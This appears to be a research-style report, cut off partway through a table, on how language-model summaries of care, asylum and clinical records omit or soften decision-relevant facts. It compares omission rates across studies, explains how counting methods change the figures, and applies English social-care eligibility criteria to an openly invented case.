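# Detecting decision-relevant omissions when language models summarise records about vulnerable people

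## What a decision-relevant omission is

Hospitals and public services now use large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to summarise case notes, medical charts and interview transcripts. The people who read these summaries often have to make a decision about the person in the record. A decision-relevant omission occurs when a summary leaves out a fact on which that decision depends, such as a recent fall or a threat from a relative. This can happen even when every sentence in the summary is accurate.

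Summaries are still useful because, without one, often nobody will have read the whole file. Electronic care files often span decades and practitioners cannot read all of them, as Rickman points out in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025), and people have come to avoidable harm because workers did not know about important details in the file.

### Who reads the summaries

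In a care assessment, a social worker writes up what an older or disabled person needs, and care managers use that record to judge how much help the person should get and how soon. At hospital discharge, a summary of the stay goes to the clinicians who take over the patient's treatment, and a tool for these summaries is part of a UK government programme that Parker (2025), in *Transcribing trust*, describes. In an asylum claim, a caseworker decides whether to grant protection after studying an interview transcript that can run to 50 pages or more, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). In safeguarding, police and partner agencies sort referrals about children and adults at risk of harm and assess how urgent each one is, work that the College of Policing's *Robotic process automation (RPA) in multi-agency safeguarding hubs (MASH)*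 sets out. (The College's page concerns rule-based software, so it is evidence about the setting and not about machine-written summaries.)

More than half of England's local authorities already use language models to support social workers, according to the LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025). The Home Office gave its asylum summarisation tool to all caseworkers in April 2026.

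### Omissions, commission errors and softening

The source record is whatever the model receives to summarise, such as notes, a transcript or a file. An omission is something that the source record establishes and the summary does not convey. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a study of automatic checks on AI-written clinical notes, uses nearly the same definition. If a patient never mentioned her chest pain, the summary has not omitted it, even if a good doctor would have asked about it, because the fault lies in the interview. A summary can also convey a fact in different words. If the record says a patient "lives alone", a summary that says she "has nobody else at home" has not omitted that fact.

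A commission error, by contrast, occurs when the summary adds something the source record does not support, or changes something it does. Researchers often call unsupported additions hallucinations. Fox and colleagues describe an audit of three commercial note-writing products in which two produced notes of telephone consultations that recorded a physical examination, which is impossible by telephone. Alterations can be subtler. In one clinician-written reference note, a doctor's "i think you've got a little contusion" had become a definite diagnosis.

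Softening lies between the two: the summary keeps a fact but words it so weakly that the reader can't tell how serious it was. Rickman took 617 real care records, made otherwise identical male and female versions of each, and had several models summarise both. In one pair, Google's Gemma model wrote that a man had gone into hospital after a fall and received treatment for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19. For the woman with the identical history, it called the three illnesses "subsequent health complications". In another pair, the man's summary mentioned a serious fall and a fractured bone in the neck, while the matching sentence for the woman referred only to her "current situation and her healthcare needs". This second example is an omission, because a reader could not tell from that sentence that anyone had fallen.

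Whether a summary softens a fact or omits it depends on how finely the reviewer divides the facts. A reviewer who lists "became ill in hospital" as a single fact will find it, softened, in the woman's summary, while one who lists delirium separately will find it missing. Neither reviewer is wrong, but they would report different omission rates for the same text, and a care manager would surely want to know about the delirium.

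A summary can soften an event without using a euphemism, by giving it too little space or emphasis. In *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026), psychologists found that models summarising life-story interviews did not reliably pick out emotionally weighty events and give them due emphasis. Those interviews were not case files that a caseworker would act on, but an asylum interview or a safeguarding referral may contain the same sort of material. A caseworker could easily miss one line about an assault in the middle of a paragraph about housing.

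### When a missing fact is a fault

Every summary leaves facts out, and an omission is a fault only if the missing fact matters to a decision the reader has to make. Suppose a hospital chart records that a patient lives alone on the third floor of a building with no lift. A pharmacist checking her doses does not need this fact, but it may settle the question for a nurse judging whether she can go home on Friday.

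In his February 2026 blog post *Dont ignore omissions!*, the computer scientist Ehud Reiter makes the same distinction. He argues that an evaluator should identify the content a text needs to serve its purpose and check that it is there. The rest can be left out, and including it may make the text less useful. Machine translation is simpler in this respect, Reiter notes, if one assumes that everything in the source should appear in the translation, but that assumption does not hold for summaries.

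Fox and colleagues report figures that give a rough idea of how much a summary can legitimately leave out. A simple automatic method for listing every fact in a medical consultation found about 62, while lists written by hand averaged 24.1. The comparison is loose because the handwritten lists cover only some of the consultations, but a checker that required all 62 facts would mark down many good notes. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that their own benchmark, which tests whether facts from the transcript appear in the note, sets a stricter standard than adequate clinical documentation, since a concise note can properly omit some facts.

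A decision-relevant omission must also be one that could change what a competent decision-maker does, given the decision the summary is meant to inform. The word "could" is there because the care manager might have approved the same package of help anyway, and a separate test is needed to show whether a particular omission did change a decision. The word "competent" excludes a reader who would have ignored the fact even if the summary had included it.

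*Detecting Omissions in LLM-Generated Medical Summaries* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar definition. It defines a critical omission as missing information that is essential to clinical decisions or to an overall understanding of the patient's situation. The second part is looser than the definition used here, because many facts help a doctor understand a patient without affecting any decision. Studies also differ in what they count as an omission. Oukelmoun and colleagues, like Reiter, use the word only for important information, whereas Fox and colleagues apply it to any missing fact that was established in the consultation and then grade how much each one matters. Omission rates from different studies therefore cannot be compared directly.

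*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, a study of 100 hospital visits, shows why omissions are worth grading. The models could write accurate summaries but were liable to leave out clinically relevant information. Individual errors had a low potential for harm on average, but a low average is compatible with a few very dangerous omissions among many trivial ones. A count of omissions alone is therefore a poor guide to safety, whether the count is high or low.

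### Why a gap is harder to see than an invention

To check for invented content, a reviewer splits the summary into separate claims and searches the source record for each. An omission, as Fox and colleagues put it, "leaves no text to point at". To find one, the reviewer has to work out from the source record what the summary should have included, then check whether it is there. This takes longer and requires some knowledge of the decision.

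The ordinary reader is in a worse position than the reviewer to notice an omission. She uses the summary so that she doesn't have to start with the whole record, and if it is fluent and accurate, nothing in it prompts her to go back. She may notice an invented detail because it conflicts with something else she knows, such as a physical examination reported from a telephone appointment, but a missing allergy creates no such conflict.

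It is less clear that people who are actively looking for faults miss omissions more often than false statements. In a study by Biro and colleagues (2025), cited by Fox and colleagues, physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. They caught omissions about as often as objective errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. Messages to patients are a different task from case summaries, and Fox and colleagues treat the comparison as indicative only. If the comparison holds, the added difficulty of detecting omissions applies more to automatic checkers than to human reviewers, who miss most faults of both kinds.

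Research has paid far more attention to inventions than to omissions. Reiter searched the papers of ACL 2025, one of the main conferences on language technology, and got 96 hits for "hallucination" and none for "omission". For EMNLP 2025, another large conference, the counts were 64 and 1. These quick keyword searches would have missed work that uses terms such as "completeness" or "coverage", but the imbalance is probably real. In a collection of papers from early 2024, Reiter found about five times as many on hallucination as on omission. Oukelmoun and colleagues reviewed the datasets available for testing summaries and found that they mostly target false or inconsistent statements. Reiter suspects that the neglect is related to the difficulty of measuring omissions, since researchers like problems they already know how to measure. The neglect is odd in medicine, where several audits of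 AI-written clinical notes have found omissions to be the most common type of error.

### How to read a checker's results

Checking summaries by hand is slow, so developers often use an LLM judge, a second language model instructed to read the source record and the summary and flag any problems. Two rates describe how well an LLM judge or a human checker performs. The detection rate is the share of flawed summaries that the checker flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound summaries that the checker flags.

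Neither rate means much without the other, because a judge that flags everything has a perfect detection rate. One of the judges that Fox and colleagues tested flagged 42.3% of the notes with an omission, but it also flagged 32.1% of the notes with nothing removed. If a hospital ran this judge on 1,000 notes, 100 of which had an omission, it would flag about 42 of the flawed notes and about 289 of the 900 sound ones. Staff would have to re-read about 331 notes, of which only about one in eight would have an omission, and the judge would miss about 58 flawed notes.

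Another number, Cohen's kappa, describes how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. Raters who use the same label most of the time will agree often even if they are guessing, so the raw percentage of agreement flatters them. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases on which the raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Suppose two nurses sort 100 facts into "vital" and "minor", and each calls 20 of them vital. If they labelled at random in those proportions, they would agree on about 68 facts (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68). If they agree on 84, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, which is halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when the raters never differ.

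Kappa varies widely with the question. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade how much individual facts mattered, kappa was 0.177 without written guidance and 0.662 with a written scale, though the pair of models and the set of facts had also changed. In the study by Oukelmoun and colleagues, two surgeons sorted summaries into complete ones and ones with omissions, and kappa reached 0.82. That is high, but the omissions were large, because the flawed summaries came from reports that had lost about half their sentences. Agreeing on a single missing line would be harder. When the same surgeons judged whether a human or a model had written a report, kappa was only 0.10. The researchers wanted a low value here because they intended their synthetic reports to pass for real ones.

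### What makes a person vulnerable here

A person is vulnerable in this setting when they depend on the decision and have little chance to see or correct the summary behind it. Age and illness often contribute to both, but a patient who reads her own discharge summary and rings her doctor about a missing medicine has some protection, however ill she is. The people in Rickman's care records had an average age of 82.5, and some had dementia. Many people in that position could not spot what had been left out of a summary of their own needs, even if someone offered it to them. Rickman expects an in-person assessment to correct part of a false first impression, but not all of it.

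Even healthy asylum claimants may be unable to catch an omission. They can correct the record of their interview but cannot see the summary of it, according to Illingworth (2026) in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*. Open Rights Group, a campaign group that wants the Home Office to suspend the tool, reports in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* that claimants do not learn that AI has summarised their case. A legal opinion the group commissioned pointed to possible breaches of data protection law if claimants cannot correct inaccurate summaries of their personal data.

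The Home Office describes its summaries as an aid that cannot replace any part of the decision. In a written answer of April 2026, the minister Alex Norris said that decision-makers must read all the evidence in a claim (Parallel Parliament, *Asylum*, 2026). If they read it carefully, an omission in the summary harms the claimant much less. Illingworth, however, maintains that the summary is what the decision-maker actually reads. Either way, the claimant does not check the summary, and much the same is true of a person with dementia whose social worker uses an AI note-taker. Both then depend on the professional who reviews the output, and Parker (2026), in *Scribe and prejudice?*, warns that a poor review in social work could have serious consequences.

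## How much people and language models leave out

Clinicians also leave important facts out of notes and summaries, and how often they do so is the baseline for judging a language model. A model's summary with two omissions is an improvement if the doctor's would have had four. Nearly all counts of omissions come from medicine, so the figures below cover hospitals and general practice, not social care or asylum work.

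### What clinicians leave out

After a hospital stay, the discharge summary should tell the patient's own doctor what happened and what needs doing next. A 2007 review in JAMA of how well this works, led by the American physician Sunil Kripalani, covered 55 observational studies and 18 controlled studies of ways to improve it. Depending on the study, diagnostic test results were missing from 33% to 63% of discharge summaries, discharge medicines from 2% to 40%, and follow-up plans from 2% to 43%. About 65% did not mention tests with results still pending, and around nine in ten did not record what staff had told the patient or family. Kripalani told Today's Hospitalist, in *The wrong stuff: big gaps in discharge communications*, that he was struck by how many hospitals followed no structured process.

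Some of these gaps may not strictly be omissions, since a summary can't include a conversation that nobody recorded in the chart. Often the larger problem was that the summary had not arrived. Between 12% and 34% of summaries were available at the patient's first visit after discharge, and between 51% and 77% after four weeks, so many patients were first seen without any summary. The studies all date from before the end of 2006. Electronic records have presumably sped up delivery since, but a doctor can still forget to mention a pending biopsy.

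Smith and colleagues (2005), in *Missing clinical information during primary care visits*, surveyed 253 clinicians at 32 primary care clinics in Colorado about 1,614 visits. The clinicians reported that important information was missing in 13.6% of the visits, most often laboratory results, followed by letters and dictated notes. In 44% of these cases, they thought the missing information was at least somewhat likely to adversely affect the patient.

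This figure is probably too low. According to eWeek's *Study Finds Doctors with EHRs Have More Complete Patient Information*, the survey asked only about information the clinician knew existed, and did not count anything that turned up before the visit ended. The figure is also not an omission rate for summaries, because about half of the missing information was in another organisation's files. After adjusting for other differences between visits, the survey found that the odds of missing information were 1.78 times as high for recent immigrants as for other patients, and 2.78 times as high for people with more than five medical problems as for people with none.

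A recording of the consultation allows a stricter test, because a reviewer can compare the clinician's note with what the two people said. In their study of automatic checks, Fox and colleagues did this for 53 clinician-written notes of mock GP consultations. Every note differed from its transcript in ways that mattered, with an average of 10.7 such discrepancies per note. Including trivial ones, there were 1,030 discrepancies, of which 574 (nearly 11 per note) were missing facts. Researchers commonly use these "reference" notes as the correct answer when they score a model.

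Researchers at the Regenstrief Institute made a similar comparison with real patients at five Veterans Affairs clinics in the American Midwest. *Patient Concerns Often Missing From Medical Records* (Healthcare Innovation, 2024) reports that the clinicians' notes left out most of the issues patients had raised. A model that summarises these notes can't restore the missing issues, and a reviewer who checks the summary against the notes won't see that they are missing.

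### What a structured handoff changes

At the end of a shift, one clinician hands responsibility for a patient to another, usually with a short written note and a conversation. The I-PASS programme gives this handoff a fixed order. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situational awareness and contingency planning, and synthesis by the receiver (ACP Hospitalist, *Resident handoff quality, adverse event rate improved after I-PASS implementation*, 2022).

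The fixed order makes some omissions visible. Suppose the outgoing doctor describes an 84-year-old woman's chest infection well but forgets to mention that she becomes confused at night and tries to leave the ward. In free text, nobody can see that anything is missing. Under I-PASS, that fact belongs in the contingency section, and both doctors can see if that section is empty. In the last step, the receiving doctor repeats the main points, which gives the outgoing doctor a chance to notice any omissions before leaving. Kripalani made much the same case for templates in discharge summaries, telling Today's Hospitalist that without one, "important information can be left out inadvertently".

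Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, tested the I-PASS handoff programme with doctors in training at nine hospitals. They measured errors for six months before and six months after a six-month training period. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable injuries fell 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100, according to Medical Xpress (2014). All the key elements the researchers had specified in advance also appeared more often in both written and spoken handoffs, according to Physician's Weekly.

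The last result bears most directly on omissions, since a medical error can have many causes. It is hard to tell which part of the programme caused the improvements. The hospitals introduced training, observation by senior staff and a publicity campaign along with the five headings, and a before-and-after comparison can't rule out the effects of other changes over the same months. Better handoffs may not always measurably improve patients' health either. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, examined 705 handoffs and found lasting improvement in eight of nine elements, but no statistically significant change in readmissions or in the complications they tracked.

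### Results from the GPT-4 period

The most cited omission rates for model summaries come from versions of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in 2023. These rates are out of date as measures of what models can do, but they are still useful for showing what kinds of fact models leave out and how the counting method affects the result.

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports 18 experiments, each producing notes for 25 consultations. Fifty doctors checked the 450 notes, two to a note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. To find omissions, the doctors marked each clinically relevant sentence in the transcripts that was missing from the note, for a total of 1,712 of 49,590 sentences (3.45%). To find hallucinations, they checked the sentences in the notes and marked 191 of 12,999 (1.47%).

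The two percentages have different denominators, which is easy to miss because the paper's abstract gives both next to the figure of 12,999 sentences. The omission rate looks small partly because a transcript is full of greetings, repetition and small talk that no note should contain. The same count comes to 3.8 omitted sentences per note.

Asgari and colleagues called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. They found that 44% of hallucinations were major, against 16.7% of omissions, and concluded that hallucinations are more likely to lead to harm. That seems right for any single error, but omissions were so much more common that the notes contained 286 major omissions and only 84 major hallucinations. A hospital that wanted to reduce the total number of major errors would have done better to start with omissions.

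The instructions also affected how much the model left out. In one comparison, major omissions fell from 24 to 10 across 25 notes after the prompt was revised to tell the model always to record whether the patient had drug allergies, to give each medicine's dose and frequency, and to include important negative findings. In another series, repeated revisions reduced major omissions from 61 to none. This looks like I-PASS applied to a model, in that somebody had decided beforehand what the note must contain. Extra steps did not always help. When the model had to extract a list of facts before writing the note, it made 47 major omissions, about twice the 24 it made with the ordinary structured prompt. All of the researchers worked for Tortus AI at the time and started from the prompts in the company's product, so they had an interest in showing that its notes could improve.

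In Williams and colleagues' *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, two emergency doctors reviewed each of GPT-4's summaries of 100 visits. They found that 47% of the summaries omitted something clinically relevant, 42% contained a hallucination and 10% contained an inaccuracy. Only a third had no errors. The 42% is somewhat inflated, because the most common hallucination was filling in words the hospital had blacked out to protect patients' identities.

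The summaries most often left out findings from the physical examination, such as a heart murmur or a cut. Some of the rarer omissions matter more for this report. One summary did not mention a concern that the patient had taken an overdose of paracetamol, and another left out a report of a suspicious injury. A GP who received either summary would have had no reason to ask about self-harm or abuse. The two omissions that the study's senior reviewer considered most dangerous were more conventional clinical ones. One summary did not say that staff had activated the emergency stroke procedure, and another left out an eye pressure measurement.

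Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, asked ten physicians at UC San Diego Health to try a summarising tool on recent patient records. The physicians wrote comments on 147 summaries. The researchers sorted the comments by theme and found 46 about missing information, 5 about hallucinations or errors, and 71 that were positive. Nobody checked every summary for omissions, so 46 out of 147 is not an omission rate. One physician complained that the summary did not mention a patient's assessment for a kidney transplant, although it was in one of the notes the tool had summarised.

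Another 27 comments concerned technical limits, mainly how much text the tool could take in. In one case it could fit only two of the patient's notes. A fact in a note that the model never received is not strictly an omission from its summary, but the physician reading the summary still misses it. Later models accept far longer inputs, so this cause should have become rarer. One of the five "hallucinations" was actually softening. The cardiologist had described a patient's narrowed heart valve as severe, and the summary described it as moderate.

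### Newer models and AI scribes

There is less evidence on more recent systems, but it suggests that omissions have persisted while hallucinations have become rare. Grolleau reported a ten-week pilot at Stanford Health Care in JAMA Network Open in May 2026. According to epocrates, a system using reasoning models drafted hospital-course summaries overnight for 11 doctors, who could use, edit or ignore them. Doctors gave safety feedback on 100 summaries, noting omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%, TechTarget reports. They rated about 88% of the unedited summaries as having no potential for harm. These doctors were treating patients at the time and may have overlooked many problems, so the difference between their 25% and the 47% from the emergency department study is not good evidence of progress. The ratio of omissions to hallucinations within each study is a better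 guide. It was roughly even in the emergency department study and about twelve to one in the Stanford pilot.

Reviewers find more omissions when they deliberately look for them. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) examined summaries of 25 hospital stays written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025. Two clinicians judged lists of sentences from the record that might be missing from each summary. They found an average of 5.6 clinically meaningful omissions per summary, counting any that at least one of them confirmed.

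AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the note. In a second 2026 paper, Fox and colleagues gather several audits of these tools, and omissions are the largest class of error in most of them. Biro and colleagues had junior doctors read scripted consultations aloud to two commercial products. Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's. Anderson and colleagues tested five products on 14 simulated consultations and found that 76.3% of errors were omissions. The highest figure, 86.3%, comes from Kernberg and colleagues, who gave transcripts to ChatGPT-4 rather than testing a scribe product.

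The share of errors that are omissions depends on how many other errors there are, so it is not an omission rate. If a developer eliminated every hallucination and changed nothing else, the omission share would rise to 100% even though the notes had improved. Biro's two products made similar numbers of errors, 66 and 61, of which roughly 55 and 33 were omissions, so one product did leave out more than the other. Readers could not have learned this from the shares alone, and they cannot tell from Kernberg's 86.3% whether ChatGPT-4 left out more than either product.

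In *One note in three*, which reports those audits, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) made the largest independent count of errors by current scribe products. They ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes, mostly in August 2026, and collected 565 notes. This is the audit that found physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. A language model searched every note for possible errors in twelve passes. After a filter for importance, 5,898 candidates remained. Two models from different developers tried to refute each one, a third model settled disagreements, and 618 candidates survived. By this strict standard, 31.3% of the notes had at least one verified failure, and 15.4% had a verified omission.

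Most of the remaining omissions were of information a clinician would want. The largest group concerned allergies and medicines. In one consultation, the doctor asked about allergies and got an answer, but the note recorded a prescription and not the allergy information. One product often left out the diagnosis. When a doctor told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, the note included the advice without saying what it was for. Fox and colleagues also found notes that softened what the doctor had said. One doctor described sudden weight gain as a warning sign that needed urgent contact, but the note put it with the routine instructions for booking an appointment. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, a smaller comparison, also found errors in every product and large differences between them.

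### One set of summaries, five rates

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, cites hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%, and published omission rates vary just as widely. Differences between models explain some of this variation, but the same summaries can also yield very different rates depending on the unit researchers count.

Suppose a model summarises ten records of 100 sentences each. Each record contains 20 facts that a reader would need, each stated in its own sentence. Two of the summaries include all 20 facts, six leave out one, and two leave out two, for a total of ten omissions. Three of the omitted facts, each missing from a different summary, are critical, meaning they could change the decision. The summaries also contain four invented statements.

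| What the reviewer counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted sentences among all sentences in the records | 10 of 1,000 | 1% |
| Omitted facts among all needed facts | 10 of 200 | 5% |
| Summaries with a critical omission | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| Omissions among all errors | 10 of 14 | 71% |
| Summaries with any omission | 8 of 10 | 80% |

From the same results, a supplier could truthfully advertise an omission rate of 1% and a critic could truthfully say that four in five summaries were incomplete. The most useful row for a care manager who reads one summary and makes one decision is the share of summaries with a critical omission, because it is the chance that her summary lacks something she needs.

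A little probability connects the first row to the last. If each sentence in a record has a chance p of being an omitted one, and omissions fall independently, then the chance that a summary of an n-sentence record has at least one omission is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In the study by Asgari and colleagues, the 286 major omissions were 0.58% of the transcript sentences, and the average transcript had about 110 sentences. If major omissions were equally likely at every sentence and independent of each other, 47% of summaries would contain at least one. The share of GPT-4 emergency summaries with a clinically relevant omission was also 47%. The exact match is a coincidence, and the true share in the first study was probably lower, because some prompts produced many major omissions and others none. Even so, the two results are much closer than the papers' headline rates of 3.45% and 47%.

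By the same formula, at 0.58% per sentence, a summary of a 1,000-sentence record would almost certainly omit something major. Real files contain repetition and a lot that no longer matters, so the actual risk would grow more slowly with length. Even so, a per-sentence rate from ten-minute consultations is weak evidence that a summary of a twenty-year care file would include everything important.

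### The standard, the reviewer and the length

Two reviewers who count in the same unit can still disagree about what a complete summary must contain. Fox and colleagues measured the effect of this on 115 of their notes by changing only the instruction to the reviewing model. The strict version told the model to reject a possible error if there was any defensible reason to. The lenient version told it to keep any error that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, even a minor one. The share of notes with at least one error was 27.8% under the strict version and 96.5% under the lenient one.

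Neither figure is the true one, but the clinicians who checked the results seem to have applied a standard closer to the lenient one. A physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21 verified errors, and an independent clinician upheld 12 of 12. But they also judged every rejected candidate in their samples to be genuine, nine and four respectively, so the strict count probably understates what a doctor would want to fix. The reviewing models were especially strict about omissions, accepting only 6.1% of the candidates from the search for omissions compared with 24.6% from the search for inventions, because identifying an omission requires judging what belonged in the note. This largely explains why omissions made up only 23.1% of the verified errors, far below their share in the human audits.

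Clinician-written notes show the same effect. Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation that found about 4 omissions per human-written note. The comparison of clinicians' notes with transcripts of mock GP consultations found nearly 11 missing facts per note. The second count covered every fact established in the transcript, including trivial ones, so the higher figure is not good evidence that those doctors were more careless.

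Where a fact appears in a note can matter too. The models in the scribe audit counted a fact as conveyed if it appeared anywhere in the note, and this rule accounted for ten of the 40 rejected omissions that Fox and colleagues re-examined. A nurse who looks only at the allergies box could reasonably count an allergy mentioned only in the patient's history as missing, especially if she has twenty patients to see.

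Results also depend on which person or model does the reviewing. Given the same strict instruction, one developer's model flagged 27.8% of notes and another's flagged 54.8%. Human reviewers are not clearly more consistent. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which ten clinicians judged whether errors in notes were genuine, and their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.24, apparently measured as kappa. Reviewers also find more when they are shown where to look. When Lin and colleagues gave clinicians a list of candidates from a different search method, the average number of confirmed omissions for the same 25 summaries was 3.3 instead of 5.6. Any count of omissions therefore depends partly on the search that came before it.

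Length affects how much a summary leaves out, since one a quarter as long as its source has to omit most of it, but extra words evidently help only if the model uses them for the right facts. GPT-4 cut the emergency notes from about 800 words to 235. The older GPT-3.5 wrote summaries of about 370 words from the same notes, and 50% of them had a relevant omission, slightly more than with GPT-4. One of the scribes in the 2026 audit offered a detailed and a short format, and the two had almost identical numbers of errors per note. The difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also shows that a newer model can leave out less in fewer words, which is another reason not to apply the 2023 rates to current systems.

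Failure rates also depend on the records used for testing. In the scribe audit, 43.4% of notes from one set of consultations had a verified failure, compared with 13.5% from another. A buyer who tested a product only on the easier set would underestimate how often it fails on harder consultations.

Two studies measured the share of notes with an omission and found similar figures, although their methods were very different. Taylor and colleagues asked physicians to assess 356 of their own AI-drafted notes, and 18% contained an accidental omission. Fox and colleagues later found 15.4%. Both methods probably undercount, and the agreement does not validate either figure, because the studies shared only the unit of measurement.

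### Models against human writers

In a fair comparison, a person and a model summarise the same records for the same purpose, and reviewers judge the summaries without knowing who or what wrote them. Few studies come close to meeting these conditions, and their results are mixed.

*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* describes the most favourable early result for models, a 2024 study by Van Veen and colleagues in which model-written summaries of radiology reports and other clinical texts were equal to those of medical experts 45% of the time and better 36% of the time. Most of the documents were short. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a study of simulated primary care records, clinicians gave the AI's summary the higher average rating in 25 of 70 cases. One strength of the AI's summaries in those cases was that they did not omit important information, and in one of those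 cases the clinician's summary had a significant omission. The AI's summaries contained 11 inaccuracies and the clinicians' contained 12.

The results were worse for emergency handoff notes. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* reports an average completeness score of 4.00 out of 5 for the model's notes and 4.16 for physicians' notes. But the model's notes scored 2 in 8% of ratings, compared with 2% for the physicians' notes. These low scores matter because a good average does not help a patient whose own note is incomplete. The average patient safety scores were 4.06 for the model and 4.50 for physicians.

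The strongest claim for models in the GPT-4 period was that they made fewer errors than people. Asgari and colleagues base this claim on their best prompts. One produced notes with no major omissions and about two minor ones each, compared with 4 omissions per human-written note in the earlier evaluation. But different reviewers counted the omissions for each figure, and the previous section's comparison of doctors' notes shows that this alone can change a count severalfold. In Asgari and colleagues' own experiment with clinicians, the clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions. This comparison is more trustworthy, and it suggests that the people and the model tended to make different kinds of error.

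Evidence on newer products is inconclusive. Reddy and colleagues (2026), as described by Fox and colleagues, compared eleven scribe products with eighteen human note-takers on five standard consultations. Thirty raters, who did not know who or what had written each note, scored the AI notes lower on every aspect of quality. The size of the gap is uncertain because the raters used a version of a scale on which two ratings of the same note were almost unrelated in an earlier study. According to *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* in Becker's Hospital Review, junior doctors at NYU Langone Health changed less in AI drafts of hospital summaries than in human ones, but senior doctors flagged more inaccuracies in the AI drafts. A light edit may mean that the draft was good, or that its fluency discouraged the junior doctor from checking it.

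The 2026 scribe audit had no human comparison group, so it cannot show whether the doctors in those 142 consultations would have written better notes themselves. The obvious way to find out would be to apply its strict standard to clinicians' notes of the same consultations. The comparison is even harder for long files, because clinicians in studies have time to read the whole record before summarising it, whereas social workers often read only part of the file. None of these studies measured how much social workers miss as a result.

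## Deciding which facts a summary must keep

Reviewers usually work out what a summary should have contained by using a fact list, which sets out the separate facts that the source record establishes. Before reading any summary, the reviewer names the decision that the summary will inform and looks up the legal or clinical criteria for it. She then lists every fact in the record that bears on each criterion and grades how much each fact matters. If she reads a fluent summary first, she is likely to build her list around what it mentions, and she may rate the facts it missed as less important.

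Fox and colleagues followed a version of this procedure when they built their test set of clinical notes. A language model listed the facts in each consultation from the transcript, without seeing any note. Each entry had to contain a single fact and support it with a quote of up to 25 words from the transcript. If the transcript was ambiguous, the entry had to be ambiguous too. These rules suit care records. For example, "Fell in the bath and has stopped washing" contains two facts, and a summary could easily mention the fall but omit that the person has stopped washing.

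### Criteria for adult social care

Local authorities in England decide who qualifies for care and support under *The Care and Support (Eligibility Criteria) Regulations 2015*. An adult has to meet three conditions. Her needs must arise from, or relate to, a physical or mental impairment or illness. They must leave her unable to achieve at least two of ten outcomes. This must have, or be likely to have, a significant impact on her wellbeing. The ten outcomes are eating properly, keeping clean, using the toilet, dressing appropriately, using the home safely, keeping it habitable, maintaining relationships, taking part in work or education, using local services, and looking after a child.

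"Unable" has a wider meaning here than in ordinary speech. A woman who can cook without help still counts as unable if cooking causes her significant pain, distress or anxiety, puts her or someone else in danger, or takes her much longer than normal. A summary that records only that she "cooks her own meals" may be accurate, but a manager who reads it will wrongly think she does not meet the criterion.

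A few facts can separate an eligible person from an ineligible one. The government's *Care and support statutory guidance* gives the example of two autistic men, John and Dave. Both are 32, live with a mother who does all the housework, struggle to deal with other people, and spend a lot of time alone. John is unemployed, too anxious to make friends, and lonely and depressed most of the time, so his local authority finds him eligible. Dave has a job and prefers to socialise online, where he has the relationships he considers essential, so his authority finds him ineligible. A summary about an isolated autistic man of 32 who lives with his ageing mother would fit either of them. Dave's fact list should include his online friendships, because a fact can be critical even if it counts against giving support.

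Authorities must also consider how a person's needs have varied over time. The guidance mentions a mental illness that has been under control for eight months but could get worse. A reviewer who listed facts only from the latest visit would miss it. (Parts of the guidance are out of date and under review, but the update history on the Department of Health and Social Care's *Care Act 2014* (2016) page, which runs to October 2026, does not mention any change to the eligibility criteria.)

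Written criteria are public, and nobody can adjust them to suit a particular summary. But they are better at showing which facts are relevant than which matter most. The guidance doesn't rank any type of need above another, and "significant" has only its everyday meaning. Criteria can also seem to exclude facts that any competent social worker would want to know.

### An invented record

The following case is invented, and later sections use it too. Mrs Bell is 84 and lives alone. After a home visit, a social worker writes several pages of notes, and a language model summarises them for a manager. The manager must decide whether Mrs Bell has eligible needs and whether anything has to happen before a full care plan is ready. The reviewer's list contains ten facts.

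| | Fact in the notes | What it bears on | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Her arthritis has caused two falls in the bath in the past month | Using the home safely | Critical |
| 2 | Her arthritis makes cooking so painful that she often gives up | Nutrition | Critical |
| 3 | She skips meals about three days a week because she cannot afford food | Nutrition, urgent need | Critical |
| 4 | She told the social worker that she sees no point in going on | Emotional wellbeing, immediate safety | Critical |
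| 5 | She lives alone | Relationships, risk after a fall | Supporting |
| 6 | She finds the bus tiring and now goes to her lunch club every other week | Using local services | Supporting |
| 7 | A neighbour does her shopping on Fridays | Care plan | Supporting |
| 8 | She sang in the church choir for thirty years | No criterion | Peripheral |
| 9 | She has lived on the same street since 1971 | No criterion | Peripheral |
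| 10 | The social worker arrived ten minutes late because of roadworks | No criterion | Peripheral |

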